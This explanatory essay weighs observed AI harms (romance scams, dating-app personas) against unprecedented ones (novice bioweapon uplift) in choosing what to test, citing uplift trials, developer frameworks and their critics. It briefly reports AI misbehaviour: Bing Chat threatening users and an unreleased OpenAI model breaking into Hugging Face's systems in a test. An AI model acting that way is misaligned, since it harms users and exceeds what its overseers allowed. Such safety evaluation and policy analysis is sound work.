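# Observed and Hypothetical Evidence in Choosing Which AI-Enabled Harms to Test

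## Two kinds of harm and the evidence each leaves

Companies that build large AI models usually test them for dangerous uses before release. These tests of what a model can do, called capability evaluations, help the company decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Testers have limited time and few specialists, so they must choose which dangers to look for. Some are crimes that people already commit in large numbers, and testers can count the complaints, losses and banned accounts. Others have never happened, and testers can only estimate them from experiments and expert opinion. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much this difference should matter in choosing what to test.

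### Two cases

In April 2026 a China-based app studio was running more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. About three in four profiles in a user's feed were personas run on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Users had a message quota and paid for more. The studio also hired real people, mainly for the video calls and social-media follows that Claude could not do, which kept customers from growing suspicious.

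People ran this kind of deception by hand before they had chatbots. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of the "romance-baiting" business in Southeast Asia. Workers in scam compounds, many of them trafficked, befriend strangers by text for weeks, and then a senior colleague takes over and talks the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the texting. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI running the whole scam, mainly, they said, because trafficked labour was still cheaper. The dating-app studio had gone further and automated the conversation itself, though it sold messages rather than fake investments.

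This is an amplified harm, one that already occurs without AI and that AI makes more frequent, cheaper or more severe.

The other case is an experiment that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted the steps a biologist takes to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed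 the core sequence of steps (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The worry behind the experiment is that a novice might one day do the same with a dangerous pathogen. That would be a net-new harm, meaning one that a given actor could not cause at that scale or cost without advanced AI. OpenAI uses "net new" as a formal criterion when it decides which dangers to track. A harm can be net new for one actor even if others could already cause it. The Soviet Union employed thousands of researchers in a biological weapons programme, but a novice able to make such a weapon would be new.

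Both definitions compare the world with a world that lacks the AI system. The counterfactual is what would have happened in that other world, and the baseline is the level of harm or human performance there. Uplift is how much better an actor does with AI than the same actor would do without it. In the Active Site trial, the internet-only group supplied the baseline. The dating apps have no baseline, because nobody knows how many of the 25,000 users a studio staffed entirely by people would have reached.

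The choice of baseline can change what a study can show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that Reflection ran before launching its Beam model, in which novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten of them used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a model from another company. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. This comparison helps assess whether Beam adds danger when Kimi K3 is already available, but it cannot show what either model adds to an ordinary internet search, because no group worked without AI. Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help therefore rests only on low scores from very few people.

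Usage of the word "uplift" varies too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses. RAND, a policy research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. In its misuse report, Anthropic uses it for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic's figure is an analyst's estimate, since nobody observed what the real criminal would have done without AI. Hong and colleagues measured a difference between two randomly assigned groups of volunteers, so the two kinds of "uplift" cannot be listed as the same measure.

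### Capability, uplift and realised harm

It is easy to confuse a model's capability (what it can do), its uplift (how much it helps a person), and realised harm (the damage that follows in the world).

Capability is the easiest to test, and testers can do so for both amplified and net-new harms. In biology, *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine laboratory knowledge with software skills, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote and ran a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. On a separate test of specialised virology troubleshooting questions, the best model got 43.8% right, while virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

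Gressel and colleagues built a comparable test for romance scams. They told 22 volunteers to expect a week of texting with two people, but one of the two was an AI agent that made small typos, paused before replying and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human with 18%. This is good evidence that a model can keep up the pretence for a week and win trust, but weaker evidence that it beats a professional scammer, since the human partners had six hours of training and real scammers have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may account for some of the gap.

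Uplift is harder to measure because the result also depends on how a person uses the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Yet the AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so their answers didn't reflect some of its capability.

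More of the benefit of AI help is lost in a physical laboratory. The AI users in the Active Site trial asked for their first materials sooner than the others but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate, partly because the models often produced wrong genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. Its results are compatible with AI users finishing anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to more than two and a half times as often. Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit short of completion, with AI users getting further through the steps of each task. It is fair to conclude that the trial detected no uplift in finishing, but not that AI gave no uplift.

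AI seems to help most with writing a plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Such a plan may still fail in the laboratory. Researchers also cannot recruit terrorists for these studies, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out, so they have to guess which of terrorists' traits matter and look for those traits in a sample of ordinary people.

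The two kinds of harm differ in their record of realised harm. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025 and $8.6 billion to investment fraud, though a romance-baiting victim could plausibly appear under either heading. Across all types of internet crime, it received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the trade publication PPC Land. AARP, the American association for older people, puts the losses of those aged 60 and over at $7.7 billion. The FBI also counted complaints involving AI for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

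No comparable record exists for pathogens built by novices with AI. The closest evidence is five observed cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists rather than novices, and several of the scientists were on state-supported projects. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm or take the cases as a sign of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude. It also concedes that its evaluations, however good, cannot show that anyone would turn a capability into a weapon.

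The contrast is less sharp than a table of dollar losses suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on AI risks "uneven". It finds robust empirical evidence for some risks, including harms from AI-generated media, but only models, theory and controlled laboratory studies for others. However, it warns that systematic data on how often AI-enabled crime happens and how badly it hurts people remain limited, partly because embarrassed victims stay silent. So there is plenty of evidence that amplified harm happens, but rather poor evidence of how much of it AI causes.

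### Who produces the evidence, and when

| Producer | What it produces | What this measures | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and consumer agencies | Totals of complaints and losses | Realised harm | Months after the end of the year in question |
| Security teams, at AI developers and security firms | Accounts of malicious use they have detected | Real offenders' methods, sometimes the damage | After release, often months after the events |
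| Developers' evaluation teams | Capability evaluations, small uplift studies | Capability, some uplift | Before release |
| Academic and independent laboratories | Benchmarks, trials, interviews | Capability, uplift, offenders' working habits | Usually after release |
| Government institutes | Capability evaluations, uplift studies | Capability, uplift | To officials and companies first, to the public later |

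Almost all the evidence available before release is about capability, and it can change what a company does. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological misuse, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Bengio and colleagues describe these safeguards as precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had not definitively shown in testing that their models reached their own danger thresholds, but could not rule it out.

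All the other evidence comes late. Someone who lost money in January 2025 did not appear in the public total until April 2026. Anthropic described the dating-app network about five months after the two weeks when it counted the personas. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, which is why the paper's title includes "Mid-2025". Gressel and colleagues ran their scam agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer models on sale by the time the paper came out in December 2025.

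How long evidence takes to reach people also depends on whether they are allowed to see it. UK AISI has tested AI systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of that work, is its first public analysis of the trends. Until then, it had shared its findings on more than 30 models mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. An outside researcher and an official deciding on the same risk in 2024 could have had quite different evidence.

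Nobody has figures on realised harm of either kind for a model that is about to be released. For fraud, evaluators can at least extrapolate from what criminals did with earlier models. For a novice building a pathogen, they have capability results, a handful of uplift studies and no known cases. The lack of cases doesn't show whether the danger is remote or only a few models away.

Amplified and net-new harm are the ends of a scale, and hacking lies somewhere in the middle, because the crimes are familiar but some of the attackers look new. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had so far mainly sped up or enlarged existing methods of attack. They found it hard to tell how much AI had contributed to the rise in attacks, since better detection also raises the count. In the first eight months of 2026, Anthropic disrupted a politically motivated hacker who had used stolen access keys and sustained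 a campaign against several victims. Anthropic judged that such a campaign would have taken many skilled operators only a year earlier. Statistics may group data theft by one person using a chatbot with data theft by a large gang, even though the lone thief's case is close to the definition of a net-new harm.

It is unclear whether unequal evidence pushes evaluators toward the harm they can count, toward the one they can only imagine, or toward both in different ways. They may look where evidence is easy to find (the "streetlight effect") or dismiss whatever they cannot count (the "McNamara fallacy"), and either habit would favour fraud. The safeguards of 2025 point the other way. Developers added them for biological weapons, where there were no victims to count, while three widely used content filters caught none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through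 them. That failure may have little to do with priorities, since friendly messages look innocent one at a time, but it does make it harder to believe that unequal evidence simply favours fraud.

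## The case for testing harms that are already observed

Some critics think that companies and governments pay too much attention to AI harms that have never happened and too little to those that have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object mainly to the numbers that people attach to unprecedented catastrophes. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to where the attention goes. All four write mostly about public policy, but their reasoning also applies to an evaluation team with a fixed number of specialists:

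1. Observed harms have victims now.
2. People can check estimates of these harms against events and correct them.
3. Nobody can refute an estimate of a harm without precedent, and alarming estimates can serve AI developers' interests.
4. Time spent testing for one harm is time not spent on another.
5. Evaluators should therefore put their effort where the evidence is.

### Present victims and imagined ones

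In 2023, hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. Hanna and Bender responded later that year in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that were already happening, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, and wrote that outsiders cannot check much of this research because companies keep their data secret.

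They still hold this view. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, they discussed Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI as a threat to human existence. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides, and Bender said the whole discussion was "about something imagined, rather than something real". Bender told the BBC the same month that AI companies are in effect saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Their newsletter had already criticised a report from Sanders's Senate committee that predicted AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) pointed out that the committee's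 staff got their analysis from ChatGPT and interviewed no workers facing displacement.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways a company can benefit from advertising the dangers of its own product. Talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful, which attracts investors. It gives executives a leading role in writing the rules, and lets them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding it for the ones they sell today. It also draws attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance. But a company can also benefit from a warning that is true, so these motives are a reason to check its claims, not to dismiss them.

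Part of Hanna and Bender's case has become weaker. In 2023 they compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, and on the podcast Bender described AI agents as text-extruding machines hooked up to other software. After biology results like those from ABC-Bench, low capability is no longer a good reason to call a danger imaginary. Their complaint that hypothetical dangers draw attention away from observed harms could still be right.

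Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In one experiment, they appeared to make people think present harms would be less serious, but a larger experiment did not reproduce this result. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

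These results count against the idea that frightening headlines crowd out readers' other worries. They don't settle whether the same thing happens to budgets, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that funding and regulatory attention remain open questions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the claim that existential risk distracts from other harms largely unsupported in politics. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. Trade-offs are more likely in an evaluation team than in public opinion, because a person can worry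 about two things at once but a biologist who spends a month on virus protocols can't spend that month on romance scams.

### Estimates that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor explain their objection to the numbers. They consider three ways someone could try to justify a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction".

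One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of comparable drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class, since we cannot infer from the extinction of animals or the Industrial Revolution whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

Another way to estimate an unobserved risk is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any whose impact people have observed, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

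That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Even after months of trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a better track record doesn't make a forecaster more trustworthy on rare events. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred, overstating it by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree about only 1% of events, and by less than one percentage point, so their track records would be nearly the same.

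If ε is the 1% floor, the exaggerating forecaster's average falls short of the better forecaster's by only about ε² under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it falls short by about ε³. Luck shifts an average of N scores by roughly √(0.1/N). Distinguishing the difference from luck would therefore take around 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score, too many for anyone to catch the exaggeration in practice.

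Estimates that are too low are easy to catch. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty. Unsure forecasters therefore have an incentive to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one of several reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high.

This argument is strong against ranking harms by their estimated probability of ending the world, but weaker against testing for net-new harms, because testers mostly measure what models and their users can do, and a second trial could contradict a result like Active Site's. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because people can check whether those forecasts were right.

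*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero and more research could settle the matter. This definition even gives a reason to test such risks. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The paper considers catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its users' intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative danger it discusses. It calls the risk of bioweapons "real" but denies that this is specifically an AI risk.

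Estimates of observed harm can also be hard to check, because fraud totals do not show how much of the fraud involved AI. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The case for testing observed harms therefore depends partly on evidence that people could collect but mostly have not.

### What evaluators would test

Evaluators who accepted the argument would start from records of real incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. It sorts the causes into six groups, three of them intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of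 human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting.

The intentional cases include hateful recordings that users of the online forum 4chan made in celebrities' voices with software from ElevenLabs. State-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT for phishing, and criminals used it to write malware. Dozens more cases involve apps that produce sexual images of real people, overwhelmingly women and girls, without their consent.

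Hoffmann recommends asking whether a model can do a malicious task, how well it does so, and what it adds to existing methods. For impersonation, evaluators could test whether a voice model will copy a real person's voice without proof of consent, and whether the copy fools people who know the speaker. For scam scripts, they could run week-long conversations, as Gressel and colleagues did. They could measure how often an image model turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual one, and how much they have to reword the request before it does. For routine intrusion, they could ask a model to write phishing emails and malware or to exploit stolen passwords, and compare the results with those of tools criminals already have.

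Teams that choose tests based on observed harms would also test weaker systems. Hoffmann found that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability. For example, image generators have existed since about 2017, but pornographic incidents surged after "nudify" apps became widely available online. A team that tests only its company's most powerful model could miss this kind of harm.

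But incident counts are a poor guide to how evaluators should divide their work. The database relies on journalists, so it overrepresents whatever attracts their attention. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 to AI failures such as errors and biased output. Evaluators who divided their time according to the counts would spend much of it on products like faulty facial recognition and less on crime. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, and a responsible developer's tests cannot stop somebody else from building a harmful model.

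Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the model is the right place to stop most misuse. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Blocking all such emails would hurt honest users, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training. Evaluators who agreed would test whether a model's phishing emails get past a company's defences, as well as whether the model will write them.

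### From "no probability" to "low priority"

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody knows how likely this is" to "this can wait", because a harm of unknown probability could still be likely. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay argued that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), also criticises commentators who dismiss existential risk in favour of present harms, and asks why people should not care about both.

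The size of a harm matters as well as its likelihood. A harm that would kill a thousand times as many people as another, but is a thousandth as likely, has the same expected death toll. Evaluators who cannot tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk therefore cannot tell which harm has the higher expected death toll. That uncertainty does not justify ranking the unprecedented harm either first or last.

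Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. In both, a large enough imagined loss outweighs everything else, however weak the evidence for it. They also think a government owes people a justification based on more than a guess before it limits their freedom.

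Both replies count against a ban on publishing open-weight models, but much less against a test, which takes staff time and restricts nobody until someone acts on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor, two leading critics of speculative forecasts, support at least one kind of test for a harm that has never happened. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they recommend asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find gaps in society's defences.

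Another difficulty is that concrete evidence of an existential danger may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this at the start of their 2024 essay, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also discusses it.

### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They want governments to strengthen defences that would help against many dangers and to watch for new ones, so that nobody has to predict which will arrive. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous supplies. Anyone building a weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, whether or not AI wrote the plan. For unknown harms, they propose early warning systems, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon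 Requires Endurance*, an analysis for RAND, Jackson (2026) also argues for making resilience central to national AI strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. The early internet let malicious programs spread from machine to machine and cause billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, repairing flaws faster and paying outsiders to report them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and defenders use the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk too.

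Resilience reduces the need for forecasts but does not remove it. Somebody still has to judge that engineered viruses are enough of a threat to justify screening orders for genetic material. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that correcting ordinary human failings would deal with existential risk. They say people may have to study the disasters first to know which failings matter most. Some of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour also depend on how AI is expected to develop. They would encourage the release of open models, which they say would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

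Monitoring works best for harms that begin small or happen often. A bank can learn from the first thousand voice-cloning scams and protect later customers. But the first successful attempt to cause an engineered pandemic might be the disaster itself, so monitors would have to notice failed attempts or suspicious purchases beforehand.

Defences also take time to build. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) questioned whether AI is a normal technology and concluded that its dangers justify extraordinary government action. In their 2026 reply to that conclusion, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that the American government in particular is poor at the patient, many-sided work it requires. A developer with a model to release next month has to decide based on today's defences, including any gaps in them.

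## The case for testing harms that have never happened

AI companies already test for some harms that have no victims. The clearest formal statement of when they should is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company chooses the dangers it prepares for. The second version, from April 2025, is about "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI routinely tests for a danger, and prepares safeguards against it, when the danger meets five criteria:

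1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which advanced AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the level of death or damage given above.
4. Net new: the actor could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021.
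5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Romance scams meet some of these criteria. The pathway to harm is obvious, and Gressel and colleagues showed that researchers can measure how well a model wins trust. But people ran such scams before chatbots existed, and banks and police can respond as losses build up. The recorded losses are also too small. Even the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2025 is far below the severity line of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many harms below that line, so a danger that fails the criteria may still get attention elsewhere in the company.

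None of the five criteria depends on how often a harm has happened. "Measurable" means that testers can measure the capability, not that anyone can count the harm. A test of whether a model helps novices plan the construction of a virus can therefore meet this criterion, although there are no novice-built viruses to count. In a footnote, OpenAI calls its experience with released models an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that net-new risks may still require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

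### Why 2021?

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the tools of 2021 are roughly those people had before chatbots were in common use. If a company compared each model only with the one before, rather than with a fixed baseline, small improvements could add up to a large danger that no single comparison would reveal. Reflection's Beam model could count as dangerous under OpenAI's standard even if it added nothing to its rival Kimi K3, as long as it gave novices meaningful help beyond what they had in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to comply with Californian and European law, uses the same baseline for biological and chemical weapons.

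The choice of baseline year can decide whether a model reaches a danger threshold. To assess how much its models speed up AI research, OpenAI compares them with what its own researchers could do in 2024. Mowshowitz (2025) objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the company's framework, that OpenAI would already have been very close to its danger threshold with a 2021 baseline.

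Competition can also weaken the protection that a fixed baseline gives. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

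A capability meets OpenAI's High threshold for danger if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and its Critical threshold if it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". Helping a novice make a known pathogen counts as High, even though the novice could not have caused that harm before.

OpenAI has begun to revise its approach. In July 2026, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another model, Astra, then appeared to be reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework. It described stronger monitoring, alignment and security, but did not mention the five criteria. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that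 Astra had reached the Critical level. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers containing models during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. The changes announced that autumn mostly concern how OpenAI controls a dangerous model, rather than how it decides which dangers to test for.

### Evidence that nobody has gathered

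OpenAI's criteria allow testing without a record of past harm, but they don't explain why the record might be a poor guide. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers an explanation. The paper responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before governments regulate AI. California's governor, for example, said that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the evidence available at any moment is a biased sample of the dangers. A high bar for evidence therefore steers regulation towards the harms that are easiest to document.

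Some harms are harder to study than others. Researchers can train a language model to stop making openly hateful statements about a group of people, and can easily check whether the training worked. The same model may still associate different groups with different traits, which is much harder to detect. Standard tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many benchmarks meant to measure how harmless a model is mostly reflected its general ability.

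A harm without precedent leaves no record until it happens. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The example supports a narrower point than they need, because the warnings were evidence. It suggests that a good record can lead people to discount signs of danger, but it gives little guidance on what to do when there are no signs.

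Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument about incentives. The organisations best placed to gather evidence may prefer not to, or may keep what they find to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They point out that a well-known article in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies.

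Hanna and Bender suspect companies of exaggerating future dangers, while Casper and colleagues suspect them of playing dangers down. Both could be right about the same company, since it may want to impress investors and reassure regulators. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's motives whether its estimate is too high or too low, but a motive to mislead does strengthen the case for letting outsiders run the tests.

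This argument also applies to many harms that are already happening. Subtle discrimination by a hiring system is an observed kind of harm, yet it can be as hard to document as a harm that has never occurred. Evaluators persuaded by Casper and colleagues would look for gaps in the evidence on both observed and hypothetical harms.

Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance about a risk is a reason to pass rules that produce evidence. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems, which are like banning a food ingredient, from rules about how developers work, which are like requiring a nutrition label. Testing is closer to the second kind. Even the seventeen authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", so their standard does not apply to a laboratory test.

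Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to inform that choice and do not recommend a particular policy.

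Testers face a milder version of the dilemma, because they can drop a useless test more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. But waiting may be worse for them, because some tests take a long time to prepare and run. A team that started planning a trial like Active Site's only after the first attack would probably not have results in time for the next several models.

### A certain loss and an uncertain catastrophe

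An invented example puts figures on the difficulty of ranking a harm whose probability nobody knows. Suppose that a new model will certainly add $1 billion a year to losses from fraud. Suppose also that it might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, with a probability somewhere between 0.01% and 1% each year. The expected loss is the cost multiplied by the probability:

- At 0.01%, the catastrophe has an expected loss of $100 million a year, a tenth of the loss from fraud.
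- At 0.1%, it has an expected loss of $1 billion, the same as fraud.
- At 1%, it has an expected loss of $10 billion, ten times as much.

The ranking depends on whether the true probability is above or below 0.1%, and nobody can measure that. Waiting would hardly help. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the probability were 1% a year and 99.9% if it were 0.01%, so a decade without one would be unsurprising in either case.

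An evaluator might try to avoid this problem by averaging over the range of probabilities, but the result depends heavily on the top of the range, which is itself a guess. If every probability between 0.01% and 1% is equally likely, the average is about 0.5% and the expected loss is about $5 billion. Spreading the chances evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the true probability is as likely to fall between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, gives about $2.1 billion. The catastrophe ranks above fraud under both methods. If the range stops at 0.1%, the same two methods give about $550 million and $390 million, and fraud ranks first.

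Expected loss also treats a single trillion-dollar catastrophe as equal to fraud that costs a billion dollars a year for a thousand years. Many people would consider the catastrophe worse, because a society can adapt to a steady loss but may never recover from a sudden one. OpenAI's fifth criterion reflects a similar concern.

Evaluators can sometimes choose between tests without knowing the catastrophe's probability, because the choice depends on how much loss each test would prevent. Suppose that testing for fraud would prevent 10% of the fraud, or $100 million a year, while testing for the catastrophe would cut its expected loss by only 1%. The second test would then save between $1 million and $100 million, so testing for fraud would be at least as good across the whole range. With the percentages reversed, testing for fraud would save $10 million and testing for the catastrophe would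 save between $10 million and $1 billion, so testing for the catastrophe would be at least as good. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt that developers can stop phishing inside the model, testing for a large observed harm may still be a poor use of a model tester's time.

### When any imagined harm can win

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager applies to this arithmetic, which gives priority to any danger if someone imagines a large enough loss. Suppose somebody warns that a chatbot could wreck the world economy in a way nobody has yet thought of, causing a loss of $100 trillion. If the yearly probability were one in 100,000, the expected yearly loss would match the $1 billion lost to fraud. No experiment could refute a probability that small, and the person giving the warning could answer any doubt by imagining a larger loss.

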